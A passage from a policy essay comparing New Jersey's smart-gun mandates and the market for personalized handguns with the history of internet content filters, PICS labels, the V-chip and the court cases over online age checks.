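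With 10,000 smart guns, which may be nearer the true number, the estimate is one death prevented every 120 years. Even if Americans bought ten million smart guns a year for a decade and kept all their old guns, smart guns would make up about a fifth of the country's guns and prevent about 67 deaths a year.

This method treats all guns as equally dangerous, so it probably underestimates the device's benefit. A gun in a hunter's locked cabinet causes almost no accidental deaths, whereas parents may buy a smart gun because they want a loaded pistol within reach. Vernick and colleagues found that deaths involving children were 3.3 times as likely as others to be preventable. According to the *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* summary for 2022, someone was playing with the gun in 41.6% of accidental deaths with known circumstances. If each of the million smart guns replaced a weapon ten times as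 risky as average, the estimate would rise to about eight deaths prevented a year.

Smart guns could save many more young people from suicide than from accidents. Cohen cites an estimate of more than 3,400 firearm suicides by young people each year, overwhelmingly with a relative's gun. If smart guns in every home prevented a third of those deaths, they would save about 1,100 lives a year, three times the most they could save by preventing accidents. Nobody has measured what fraction they would prevent. Some of the young people would know the combination to another gun or use another method, and some parents would have authorized a 19-year-old to use the smart gun.

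### Teret, Smith & Wesson and the boycott

Stephen Teret, a lawyer at the Johns Hopkins school of public health, was the most persistent early advocate of smart guns. He came from injury prevention, a field whose researchers reasoned about products much as Nader did about cars. He liked to point out that Smith & Wesson had sold a "childproof" revolver in the 1880s, with a lever in the grip that was too stiff for small hands. Teret wanted legislatures to require smart guns, so he never saw them as simply a way around legislation. In the 1990s his center drafted a model law that would require new handguns to be personalized.

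Police were interested in smart guns for a different reason. Criminals sometimes shot officers with the officers' own guns. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal engineering laboratory, published requirements for a police smart gun in 1995. Colt worked on a radio-controlled prototype, and a Florida company called iGun built a shotgun that responded to a ring.

In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the country's largest handgun maker, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration. Cities were suing gun companies over the costs of gun violence, and the agreement promised Smith & Wesson relief from many of those suits. In return, the company agreed to spend 2% of its gun revenue on technology that recognizes authorized users, and to build it into all new handgun designs within three years. It also had to put locks on its guns and hold its dealers to strict rules, including background checks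 for every sale they made at gun shows.

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, called this a surrender. Customers boycotted Smith & Wesson, and its sales collapsed. Its British owner, which had paid more than $110 million for the company in 1987, sold it in 2001 for $15 million plus the assumption of debt. The new owners let the commitments lapse, and the Bush administration did not enforce them.

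The boycott showed, two years before New Jersey passed its law, that a gun company could face ruin for cooperating with gun control, and other manufacturers surely noticed. It does not show that gun owners reject smart guns as such, because they were objecting to a package of concessions, made under threat of litigation, in which the dealer rules offended them at least as much as the technology.

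### What New Jersey's law required

New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law was a trigger mandate, a law that makes a device compulsory once it becomes available for sale. Legislators had already put $1 million into the technology, and the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* describes their aim as "fostering the development of personalized handguns by firearms manufacturers". The law would count smart guns as available once one manufacturer had delivered one production model, not a prototype, to a licensed dealer "in New Jersey or any other state".

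News reports variously gave the delay before the ban as 30 months or three years. The statute explains the difference. After the state's attorney general reported that smart guns were available, these steps would follow:

1. On the first day of the 24th month, the attorney general would tell the State Police to draw up a list of approved smart guns.
2. The State Police would have up to six months to prepare the list.
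3. On the first day of the sixth month after that, dealers could sell no handguns except smart guns and antiques.

The ban would therefore begin about 30 to 36 months after the attorney general's report, depending on how much of the allowed time the State Police took to finish the list. Because the attorney general reported only every six months, the report might come up to six months after the first delivery.

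A gun counted as a smart gun only if the attorney general found, "through testing or other reasonable means", that it was as reliable as ordinary handguns, so the law's trigger was less automatic than many people assumed. The law did not confiscate existing guns, and it exempted handguns for competitive shooting and for official police and military use. A seven-member commission would decide when smart guns were good enough for state and local police.

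Exempting police was prudent but politically awkward. Fortune (2015) reported that many advocates thought gun users would not trust the technology until police or soldiers had adopted it. New Jersey's law would have required civilians to rely on smart guns while police waited for more evidence.

State money also supported a project at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, where researchers put pressure sensors into a pistol grip to recognize how a person squeezes it during the first tenth of a second of a trigger pull. The advantage of this design was that the owner would not have to wear anything or present a finger. The researchers reported recognition rates of around 90% in early tests, so the gun would have failed to recognize its owner about one time in ten. No manufacturer brought it to market.

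### Why a reward for inventors became a threat to buyers

The legislature reasonably expected that a company that made a reliable smart gun would soon be able to sell to every handgun buyer in New Jersey without competition from ordinary guns. But the same rule gave everyone who preferred ordinary guns a reason to prevent the first sale. New Jersey has less than 3% of the American population, yet a delivery to one shop in Nebraska could start the countdown to its mandate. Gun owners in the other 49 states lost nothing directly, but many saw the law as a model that their own legislatures might copy.

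The inventor needed a dealer to sell the gun, but the dealer had little to gain. Suppose a shop could make $15,000 a year by selling 50 smart guns at a profit of $300 each. If it makes $100,000 a year from ordinary guns, losing 15% of that business to a boycott would cancel the gain. The monopoly that the law would create was years away, and the dealer would get no share of it.

Established manufacturers had even less reason to go first. A company with a full range of ordinary handguns would have helped ban them from New Jersey by delivering one smart model. Only a company with nothing else to sell could want the reward without reservation, and such companies tend to be small and short of money.

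A law's trigger can be harder to block if the state controls it. In 2023 California passed a law requiring microstamping, which marks cartridge cases with a code from the gun that fired them. As the Massachusetts commission explains, the requirement takes effect in 2028 if California's Department of Justice finds that the technology is viable and the components are available. The department announced in July 2025 that the technology was viable, and it can pay companies to make the components. Opponents can still sue, but they can't stop the process by intimidating a single retailer.

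### The pistol nobody would stock

In 2014 Armatix tried to introduce its iP1 pistol in the United States. After the owner entered a PIN on a watch, the gun would fire while it was within about ten inches of the watch. The Oak Tree Gun Club, near Los Angeles, displayed the gun early that year but disowned it after gun owners reacted angrily. Andy Raymond, co-owner of a gun shop in Rockville, Maryland, announced that spring that he would sell it. Callers threatened to kill him and burn down the shop, and he gave up the plan within about a day. Many of his critics cited New Jersey's law.

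Loretta Weinberg, the New Jersey legislator who had sponsored the law, then offered to seek its repeal if the NRA promised not to obstruct smart guns, but the NRA did not accept. That November the state's acting attorney general, John Hoffman, reported that the iP1 did not meet the legal definition of a smart gun, because anyone could fire it while the watch was close enough. The sale that Raymond's callers had tried to prevent would therefore not have triggered the ban, though neither he nor they could have known that.

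The Maryland board believes Armatix never sold its pistols in the United States. But Fortune reported at the time that a Nebraska dealer had sold some iP1s, although he would not say how many. By then Armatix was going through a German restructuring similar to Chapter 11 bankruptcy.

### The replacement law and Biofire's refusal

Governor Chris Christie blocked an attempt to replace the mandate in 2016, and Governor Phil Murphy signed a replacement in July 2019. According to Giffords, a gun-control organization, the state never implemented the old law in its sixteen years in effect. The New Jersey Legislature's *Bill Text* (2019) replaces the ban on ordinary handguns with a duty to offer smart ones. A Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission sets standards and keeps a roster of approved models. Within 60 days of the first model joining the roster, every licensed retail dealer must offer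 at least one approved smart gun, display it conspicuously, put up a sign explaining its features and take orders for the other approved models. A dealer who refuses risks a fine of up to $500 for a first offense, a fine of up to $1,000 for a second and a six-month license suspension for a third.

This is still a trigger mandate, but a much milder one, because customers can keep buying whatever they like. The burden falls on dealers, who are also the people an inventor most needs to persuade.

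The Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission has moved slowly. Its *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (2023) dates from June 2023, nearly four years after the law. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (2023) called the resolution a major step forward. According to the office's undated *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*, the commission is creating a process for adding guns to the roster, but it is unclear whether it has finished. Until the commission lists a gun, dealers have no duty to offer one.

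Kloepfer testified that Biofire "will not submit" its gun for the roster, because the duty would burden shops and could turn the product into a political weapon. But the statute allows a manufacturer "or other entity" to apply, so on its face an advocacy group could buy a Biofire pistol, pay for the tests and submit it.

Kloepfer opposes every mandate, including ones that would give his company, Biofire, a monopoly. He argues that Biofire makes one home-defense model and could not supply a whole state, so a requirement to buy smart guns would amount to a ban on buying guns. His argument is persuasive partly because it runs against his company's most obvious interest. Opposing mandates also helps sales, because Biofire needs customers who would distrust a company that wanted their other guns banned. He does want government support, including tax credits, official testing and storage laws that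 treat a smart gun as safely stored.

Biofire markets its pistol as one that owners can leave out in a living room, but the Maryland board doubts that this would comply with the state's storage rules. The board also worries that owners may become less careful about locking guns away, which would offset some of the benefit.

### The market in 2026

Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024) dates the company's first deliveries to August 2024. By June 2026, the Maryland board had found three smart guns for sale in the United States:

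| Pistol | How it recognizes a user | Price | Practical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint or face | From $1,499 | Made for home defense; sold through the company's website |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint, PIN or Bluetooth | $994.99 | Needs charging every day, or every five days in a "deep sleep" mode |
| Free State Firearms Sentry | Radio tag in a ring | $1,895–$3,495 | Sold by a few partner dealers |

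Only Biofire's pistol was on Maryland's approved list at that point, though Lodestar had applied in March. A sheriff's office in Real County, Texas, was using the Sentry to transport prisoners, a job where officers have reason to worry about someone grabbing their gun.

None of the three companies has disclosed its sales, and the board describes the market as very limited. Colt and FN, two large manufacturers that once said they were working on smart guns, appear to have stopped. No other major manufacturer has announced a smart gun.

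### Did the law kill the product?

Kloepfer says that New Jersey's mandate "froze" the field by antagonizing gun owners and scaring away investors. The Maryland board found some support for this in its own records. For years it had almost nothing to report, and activity picked up around the time of the repeal. The board, which includes representatives of both the NRA and a group that campaigns against handgun violence, adopted the 2026 report unanimously, according to the minutes in the Maryland State Police's *Presiding Officer's Written Statement for Closing a Meeting*.

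The law clearly made it harder to get a smart gun into shops in 2014. The threats against dealers are stronger evidence of this than the timing, because opponents explained the threats by pointing to the law, and the threats led Raymond to withdraw.

But the dates fit other explanations too. Kloepfer founded Biofire in 2016, when the mandate was still in force, and both Armatix and Kodiak Industries, a Utah company with a fingerprint pistol, had tried to enter the market before that. Over the same years, phone makers made fingerprint and face recognition components cheap and familiar. Biofire shipped its first guns five years after the repeal, which suggests engineering took up much of the delay. Opposition also did not depend on New Jersey's law, since Smith & Wesson's customers organized a boycott in 2000, before it passed.

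The iP1 would probably have struggled even without political opposition. It fired .22 caliber ammunition, which, Fortune noted, some gun owners consider too weak for self-defense, and it cost nearly $1,800, at least three times as much as many pistols. Its lock was also easy to defeat.

Price and size remain obstacles to smart guns, independent of any mandate. Cohen puts the price of an ordinary handgun at around $400 to $800, and Kloepfer told the Massachusetts commission that a smart gun costs four times as much to manufacture. Biofire's pistol weighs 2.6 pounds unloaded, compared with 1.9 pounds for a loaded Glock 19, a popular ordinary pistol. The extra weight is a drawback mainly for people who carry the gun on a belt rather than keep it on a bedside table.

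The law is thus a good explanation for why dealers refused the iP1, but it does little to explain why large manufacturers still stay away seven years after its repeal. Its most lasting damage may have been to investment. Early products are often bad, and companies improve them by selling them, hearing complaints and raising more money. A mandate that frightened off the first dealers would have interrupted that process even if the first pistol deserved to fail. Nobody can say how many years this delayed smart guns, because no company offered a cheap, reliable one while the law was in force.

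### What gun owners tell pollsters

Surveys of demand for smart guns have given very different results. In 2013 the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, commissioned a poll in which 14% of Americans said they would be likely to buy one. About three-quarters doubted that such guns would be reliable. In a 2015 Johns Hopkins survey of about 4,000 adults, 59% said they would be willing to buy a "childproof" gun if they were getting a new handgun, as did 43% of those who already owned guns.

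A later Johns Hopkins study, published in 2019 and cited by Cohen, helps reconcile them. Nearly 80% of the gun owners who had heard of smart guns thought dealers should be able to sell them, but only about 18% of owners said they were likely to buy one. Most had doubts about whether the gun would work when they needed it.

Differences between the questions explain much of the gap. Being willing to buy something is a weaker commitment than being likely to buy it. Few people would turn down the benefit described by "childproof", while a description of electronics makes people think of them failing. The 59% also includes people who do not own guns, some of whom may never buy one. Advocates and opponents could each quote the 2019 study accurately and leave opposite impressions, because people who approve of a product being on sale will not necessarily buy it.

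Actual orders are better evidence of demand than surveys, but there is little data on them. Kloepfer reports thousands of deposits from all fifty states. Since Americans buy millions of handguns a year, these deposits show that a niche exists, but not how large it could become. A price drop to $700 would test demand much better than another survey.

The NSSF maintains that it has never opposed smart guns, only mandates. In a statement published by the Buckeye Firearms Association, it counts New Jersey's current duty on dealers as a mandate. Still, the group has not encouraged the technology. Cohen quotes an article, *Smart Guns? Dumb Policy*, in which an NSSF executive warns that a life-or-death situation leaves no room for a second attempt at a fingerprint match.

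### Opponents who want fewer guns

Some gun-control supporters have opposed smart guns for a different reason. Daniel Webster, a public-health researcher at Johns Hopkins, has warned that they could increase deaths by attracting people who would not otherwise own a gun. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group in Washington, has long made a similar argument. Eileen McCarron of Colorado Ceasefire, quoted by Biometric Update, said the safest choice for a family is "to not have a gun", and pointed out that authorized users can still kill themselves.

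A little algebra shows when Webster's worry would come true. Suppose an ordinary gun adds a certain amount of harm to a household, and personalization removes a share *s* of it. Let *n* be the share of smart-gun buyers who would otherwise have had no gun. Each of those buyers adds (1 − *s*) of the ordinary harm, while each of the others avoids *s* of it. The average reduction in harm per buyer is:

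**(1 − *n*) × *s* − *n* × (1 − *s*) = *s* − *n***

Smart guns therefore reduce harm only if *s* is larger than *n*. If personalization removes 20% of the harm from a household gun, smart guns increase harm overall when more than one in five buyers would otherwise have had no gun. This calculation assumes that every household faces the same risk and ignores any protection a gun provides, an omission many owners would dispute. Still, the result depends on who buys the guns. Biofire targets buyers who want a gun for home defense, the reason many Americans buy their first gun, and in the 2015 survey people without guns were more enthusiastic than owners. Neither fact establishes *n*, because a first-time buyer might otherwise have bought an ordinary pistol.

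Most large gun-control organizations have accepted that risk. Giffords and Everytown for Gun Safety have both promoted smart guns, and Everytown has said they would be a "game-changer" if they became widespread. These groups assume that Americans will keep buying guns in large numbers, so they think it is worthwhile to make some of those guns safer.

The Massachusetts commission's votes in July 2025 show unusually clearly what each side would accept. Its 13 members voted 10 to 2, with one abstention, for a five-year sales tax exemption for smart guns. The NSSF's representative and both members appointed by the Republican minority leaders voted yes, and the two no votes came from Democratic state senators. The commission then voted on limiting the exemption to buyers who traded in an ordinary gun, which would have partly addressed Webster's concern. The NSSF representative and both Republican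 appointees switched to no, and the proposal passed 7 to 5.

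## Content filters as an alternative to laws on speech

Filtering software was already on sale in the summer of 1995, while Congress was debating how to keep online sexual material away from children. Opponents of a new law could therefore point to a real product, whereas smart guns barely existed when New Jersey tried to require them. The Supreme Court accepted the opponents' argument for filters in 1997 and again in 2004, but in 2025 it upheld a law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages.

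### The Communications Decency Act

The Communications Decency Act (CDA) became law in February 1996 as part of a larger telecommunications act. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for anyone who knowingly sent an "indecent" message to a person under 18, or who displayed "patently offensive" sexual material online where a minor could see it. Site owners had a defense if they required a credit card or an adult ID number, or took other effective steps to keep minors out.

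The Senate had approved the measure 84–16. Its supporters' best argument was that it would cover every child, including those whose parents knew nothing about computers. But nobody could tell a reader's age in a newsgroup or chat room, so writers there were safe only if they wrote nothing unsuitable for a child. The plaintiffs included the Critical Path AIDS Project, which published safer-sex advice in street language so that teenagers would understand it.

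Some members of the House preferred filters. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), they thought parents could already "child-proof the family computer" with commercial products. They offered an amendment as a substitute for the Senate's ban, but Congress enacted both. The amendment became Section 230, now famous for shielding websites from liability for what their users post. The same telecommunications act also ordered manufacturers to build a filter, the V-chip, into televisions. Congress evidently saw no need to choose between laws and devices, but the lawsuit over the CDA made them competing alternatives.

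### How a PICS label worked

The Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) was a standard for labeling web pages. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an industry group that sets technical standards for the web, developed it in 1995 and 1996. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and headed W3C, wrote in *Filtering and Censorship* (1997) that the creators of PICS wanted to reduce the risk of government censorship. PICS was therefore designed as a technical substitute for laws on speech.

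Before PICS, a company that sold a filter also had to compile its own list of pages to block. PICS provided a common format, so one organization's software could read another's labels. In *PICS*, Resnick and Miller (1996) compared this to specifying the position and font of a label on a package, but not its wording.

A page's publisher could write the label, and so could anyone else. Resnick and Miller's example was the Simon Wiesenthal Center, which could label neo-Nazi pages without the neo-Nazis' cooperation. They also printed a sample label that used the scales of the Recreational Software Advisory Council (RSAC), which had started by rating video games. With descriptions in place of its web addresses, and without the times of day, it looks like this:

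```
(PICS-1.1 "address of RSAC's rating service"
 labels on "1994.11.05"
 until "1995.12.31"
 for "address of the page"
 by "John Doe"
 ratings (l 3 s 2 v 0))
```

The last line gives the page 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. The label doesn't block anything. It only supplies numbers, and the filter decides what to do with them. Suppose a parent sets a browser's limits at 2 for language, 2 for sex and 3 for violence. When the child clicks on a link to the page, this happens:

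1. The browser asks the server for the page and adds a line requesting any label from RSAC's service.
2. The server sends the page, with the label in the lines of data that come before it.
3. The filter compares each rating with the parent's limit.
4. The language rating of 3 exceeds the limit of 2, so the browser does not show the page.

If the server sent no label, the software could look for one in the page's code or request one from a "label bureau", a separate server that gave out only labels. If it still found none, it followed the parent's rule, which was to either block all unlabeled pages or allow them all.

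The filter could run in several places. The browser was the most convenient, but a child could get around it by installing a different one. Products such as SurfWatch ran deeper in the computer, in its networking software. A filter could also run on a machine between the user and the internet, which Resnick and Miller thought might be the most secure option. A school, an employer or an internet provider might own that machine, and PICS worked equally well for all of them.

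### The V-chip, a filter that the law required

The V-chip applies the same idea to television. Broadcasters send a rating such as TV-PG or TV-14 as part of the signal, and a circuit in the set blocks programs rated above a limit that a parent has set and locked with a code. Every new set with a screen of 13 inches or more had to include the circuit by January 2000. The industry wrote the ratings itself, knowing that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could set up a committee to propose some if it did not.

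| | V-chip | PICS |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates the content | Broadcasters and producers | The page's publisher or anyone else |
| Where the filter runs | In the television | In a browser, elsewhere on the computer or on a network |
| Whether US law required the filter | Yes, in most new televisions | No |
| What has no rating | Mainly news, sports and advertisements | Nearly the whole web |

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, argued in *What Things Regulate Speech* (1998) that the V-chip was constitutionally benign and could even expand free speech. He reasoned that the FCC confined indecent broadcasts to late hours because it had no other way to protect children, so that justification would disappear once every television had a V-chip. Nearly every American television now has one, but the FCC still bans indecent broadcasts between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m.

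### Filters as a less restrictive alternative

American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive alternative would serve that interest as well. If challengers propose a plausible alternative, such as content filters, the government must prove that it would be less effective than the law. The challengers therefore don't have to show that filters work perfectly.

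The plaintiffs in the CDA case called Albert Vezza, chairman of W3C, as their final witness in April 1996. According to MIT News' *Vezza testifies on behalf of PICS for Internet*, he told the three trial judges that parents could choose labels from services that shared their values and ignore the rest. A children's group might rate a site as suitable for anyone over 12, while another organization might rate it unsuitable for anyone under 18. He expected PICS to come into use that summer.

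Parents could not yet use what Vezza described. The trial judges found that existing software could not screen sexual images, but that a reasonably effective method "will soon be widely available". The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that forecast when it struck down the CDA's indecency provisions in June 1997.

The government had argued that the same technology could save the law, since site owners could comply by tagging indecent pages so that filters would recognize them. The Court called this defense illusory, because the software to read the tags did not exist and nobody could know whether a recipient would use it. Future software could count against the law without also counting in its favor, because the risk would fall on different parties. If the software never arrived, a speaker who relied on tags could go to prison, whereas Congress could always pass another law.

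In 1998, Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which covered only commercial websites and only material that was "harmful to minors", a much narrower category than indecency. The maximum penalties were six months in prison and a $50,000 fine, and checking visitors' ages was a defense.

Before the final ruling on COPA, the Supreme Court considered a similar dispute about cable television. Congress had restricted sexual channels because their pictures sometimes leaked through to people who didn't subscribe. Any household could already ask its cable company to block a channel fully, though fewer than 0.5% of subscribers did. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the Court nevertheless treated blocking on request as a less restrictive alternative. It reasoned that low demand might mean that few people minded or that few knew about the option, and that the government hadn't shown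 that a well-publicized version would fail.

The U.S. Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) to keep COPA on hold until a full trial. The majority said filters might work better than the law because they can block foreign pornography, which American prosecutors cannot easily reach, and can cover email as well as websites. It added that a law would encourage American pornographers to move abroad. Adults can also switch a filter off without identifying themselves to anyone.

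Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, made the best case for the Child Online Protection Act (COPA). Filters were already on the market when Congress passed the law, and children were still seeing pornography. In Breyer's view, the right comparison was therefore between filters alone and filters plus the law.

After a 2006 trial, the judge struck COPA down in March 2007, finding that filters generally blocked about 95% of sexually explicit material. An appeals court agreed, and in January 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

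A rough calculation helps explain the disagreement between Breyer and the majority. A Pew survey published in 2005 found that 54% of online families with teenagers used a filter. If those filters were 95% effective, they kept about 51% of the material from teenagers (0.54 × 0.95). An earlier court had put the foreign share of such material at 40%, so COPA could have restricted at most 60%. Using both would have covered about 81%, because filters would also have stopped half of the foreign material, so Breyer was right that the law could add something.

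But blocking a given share of the material doesn't prevent the same share of exposure, because a teenager who wants pornography could find enough in the 40% that comes from abroad. A good filter at home would also block most of that foreign material, which COPA would not.

### The quarrel among free-speech advocates

Free-speech groups had argued that filters made the CDA unnecessary, and they then had to decide how far to support filters. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an internet policy group, continued to support PICS. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, moved from support to skepticism.

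In a 1997 white paper, the ACLU (the American Civil Liberties Union, which had led the case against the CDA) acknowledged that it had offered home blocking software to the Court as a less restrictive alternative. It still preferred such software to criminal penalties. But it thought shared rating systems were far more dangerous, and predicted this sequence:

1. PICS would become universal.
2. One or two rating systems would dominate.
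3. Internet software would include those ratings as an automatic default.
4. The default would effectively block unrated pages.
5. Search engines would refuse to list unrated or badly rated pages.
6. Governments would make self-rating compulsory and false rating a crime.

The ACLU called this scenario "theoretical but inevitable" and had some evidence for it. Microsoft's browser already supported PICS, and Netscape had promised to follow. The president of Lycos, a search engine, had challenged competitors to exclude unrated sites. Senator Patty Murray of Washington had announced legislation to penalize people who misrated their sites.

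The ACLU also worried about the burden on small speakers. Art on the Net, a nonprofit site that hosted hundreds of artists, would have had to rate more than 26,000 pages. Unlike Disney, it could not hire people to do that, and browsers might block its unrated pages even though few had any sexual content.

In *Rating the Net* (1997), Jonathan Weinberg, a law professor (not the physicist who wrote about technological fixes), explained why better labels would not solve this problem. A rating system can use factual questions, such as whether a picture shows genitals. Thousands of strangers can answer these consistently, but the answers do not distinguish a medical diagram from pornography. It can instead use questions of judgment, such as whether nudity is "artistic" or "erotic". These are closer to what parents want to know, but people with different values will answer them differently. A system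 that covers more pages needs more raters, so it can rely less on their judgment.

Jonathan Weinberg collected examples of bad filtering. America Online refused to register users from the English town of Scunthorpe because its name contains an obscene word. SurfWatch blocked a White House page with "couples" in its address. CYBERSitter blocked a site whose only questionable content was criticism of CYBERSitter. Even so, he concluded that ratings would do much less damage than the Communications Decency Act, and called them an "impressive second-best solution".

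Lessig disagreed with that ranking. His main objection was that PICS could operate "upstream" of the user, at a search engine, an internet provider or a national border. The user might never know, because the standard did not require anyone to disclose the filtering. PICS could also filter any subject, and a label for criticism of the Chinese government would work in the same way as a label for pornography.

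Lessig proposed a revised law, "CDA 2.0". It would impose civil rather than criminal penalties on people who distributed material obscene for children without checking the recipient's age. The government would offer cheap digital certificates that proved a person was old enough without revealing their name. The system would affect only that narrow category of speech and would be hard to extend to political speech. He admitted that a threat of punishment discourages speech in a way that filters do not, and that the courts might reject even his version.

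Paul Resnick (1999), in *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ*, answered the critics by listing six jobs that different people could do: choosing the rating vocabulary, assigning labels, distributing them, writing the filter, setting its rules and running it. PICS itself did none of these. He argued that a government could already block a list of addresses without PICS, and that PICS helped families more, by letting them combine one group's labels with another company's software. He therefore expected individual control to replace some central control.

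Resnick also conceded that making controls cheaper would lead to more of them, and that PICS would make it easier for governments to require self-rating. He said W3C could not have used a license to prevent abuse because it was not competent to decide who should use the technology. His colleague Joseph Reagle told Computerworld that "there is no purely neutral technology", which seems true of PICS.

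### Few people labeled and few people filtered

PICS did not succeed, though the people quarrelling over it had assumed it would. Phil Archer (2009) gives an unusually frank account of why in *ICRAfail*. He worked for more than eight years at the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), which took over RSAC's system. When people asked how many sites carried ICRA's labels, the staff would mention a database of 100,000. Archer doubts that the true number ever reached 10,000.

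Internet Explorer included RSAC's ratings from version 3, so millions of people had a PICS filter. But blocking unlabeled pages would block almost the whole web, and allowing them would let most pornography through. Labeling a site therefore brought it no extra visitors, and the labels were of no use to parents. Most of ICRA's member companies never labeled their own sites. ICRA's free filter didn't help either, because some users had to reformat their hard drives to remove it.

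W3C's *PICS Superseded by POWDER* (2009) recommended ending PICS development in favor of the more flexible Protocol for Web Description Resources (POWDER). Microsoft's *Introduction to Internet Ratings* later told programmers to stop using its PICS tools and rely on the parental controls in Windows 8 instead.

A much cruder label, the "Restricted to Adults" tag, has done better. The American pornography industry adopted it in the 2000s. The tag is a single line of code, identical on every page, and Archer calls it technically naive but "rather successful". Sites can use it without making fine judgments, and they want filters to recognize them because children are not paying customers and bring political trouble.

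The law put the V-chip in people's homes, and nearly every entertainment program carried a rating, but most parents did not use the device. In surveys by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organization, 7% of parents had used it in 2001, 15% in 2004 and 16% in 2007. Many parents who had a V-chip did not know it. In a study by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only about a quarter of mothers could work out how to program the device.

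More households used filters when they were switched on by default than when customers were only asked if they wanted them. In 2013 Britain's four largest internet providers agreed to ask customers whether they wanted a filter that covered every device in the home. The regulator, Ofcom, reported the next year that only 4% to 8% of new customers at three of the companies had accepted. One of the three, Sky, then began switching the filter on for customers who did not answer, and its take-up rose to at least 30%.

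Archer argues that demand is weak because parents expect someone else to keep the internet safe, and worry more about bullying and predatory adults than about pornography. The Pew figure of 54% suggests that he underestimates demand, at least among American parents of teenagers. But that figure comes from parents' own reports, which don't show whether the filter was still working.

### What filters blocked

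The best early test of accuracy was a 2002 Kaiser study that Resnick co-wrote. The researchers imitated teenagers' searches for health information and pornography, then ran the results through seven filters at different settings. Their sample included 2,467 health pages and 516 pornographic ones.

| Filter setting | Health pages blocked | Pornographic pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
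| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest blocked about 21 more pornographic pages in the sample, but also about 560 more health pages, so the strictest setting was a very poor choice for a school. The loosest setting worked much better than alarming early reports implied. It blocked an average of 1.4% of health pages, but about 10% of those found by searching for terms such as "condoms" and "safe sex", so the error rate can be much higher for the teenagers who most need the information.

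A filter that blocks most pornographic pages in a test does not necessarily keep children from seeing pornography. In a 2018 paper, Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the University of Oxford used interviews with more than 18,000 European children and their caregivers to estimate that between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one young person from encountering sexual material online. Filters would therefore reduce the share of young people who encounter it by between 1.3 and 5.9 percentage points. A second study, with about 1,000 adolescents and an analysis plan fixed in advance, found no significant benefit.

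These studies compared families who had chosen filters with families who had not, so they could miss a real benefit if parents tend to install filters after a child has looked for pornography. Still, an effect as large as the laboratory results suggest should have been visible. The most likely explanation is that children also use phones, friends' computers and apps that the household filter does not cover.

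### Which predictions came true

The ACLU's sequence reached only its second step. The main browsers supported PICS and RSAC's system dominated, but browsers did not block unrated pages by default, and no American law required sites to rate their pages. Labels also did not impose the feared burden on small speakers, because hardly anyone blocked unlabeled pages.

Lessig's prediction that filtering would move upstream and become invisible to users was much more accurate, although he was wrong about the technology. Schools, employers, internet providers and governments all filter other people's access, usually with commercial or secret lists. China built the world's largest such system without PICS, as Resnick had said a government could. Resnick also hoped that individual control would replace central control, but individuals showed little interest in exercising it.

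Lessig also thought courts would bar public libraries from making extensive use of blocking software. In November 1998, a few months after he wrote, a federal judge did strike down a filtering policy at libraries in Loudoun County, Virginia. But two years later Congress gave libraries nationwide a financial incentive to install filters.

### From voluntary filters to compulsory age checks

The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools and libraries to filter their computers if they accept certain federal subsidies for internet access. The requirement covers computers that adults use, though a library may turn off the filter for an adult who has a lawful purpose. The American Library Association, which had been a plaintiff against the CDA, sued again.

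In 2003 the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold the act, which had written filters into law after they were proposed as an alternative to another law. Justice Anthony Kennedy saw little problem as long as librarians unblocked sites promptly on request. A year later, his opinion in *Ashcroft* cited the library law as evidence that Congress could promote filters without banning speech.

Age checks returned at the state level. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and Texas passed a similar one that year. Under the Texas law, commercial websites must verify that each visitor is at least 18, for example with a government ID, if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Sites that don't comply face penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors gain access as a result.

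In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the challengers again argued that filters were a less restrictive alternative. At oral argument, Justice Amy Coney Barrett said from her own experience as a parent that it was hard to keep up with filters on so many kinds of device. The Court upheld the Texas law by 6 votes to 3 in June 2025. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined the *Ashcroft* majority in 2004, wrote the opinion.

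The Court changed the test rather than finding that filters worked less well than age checks. Thomas reasoned that adults have no right to avoid age checks for material that a state may keep from children, so the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the government to choose the least restrictive means. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have kept strict scrutiny and made Texas show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. She acknowledged that Texas might have succeeded.

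For the law's opponents, filters were a very successful substitute because they helped keep age checks off the American web for more than 25 years after the Communications Decency Act. To parents who wanted the protection Congress had promised in 1996, those years look like a long wait, during which most of them never used filters effectively.

Viewers can avoid the new laws' age checks by turning to sites that do not comply. David Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches before and after states introduced age checks. Searches for the largest pornography site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest one that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another state, rose by 24%. These figures support the *Ashcroft* majority's concern that a law would send viewers to sites beyond its reach. However, they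 include adults who didn't want to show identification, so they do not measure how many children the laws stopped.

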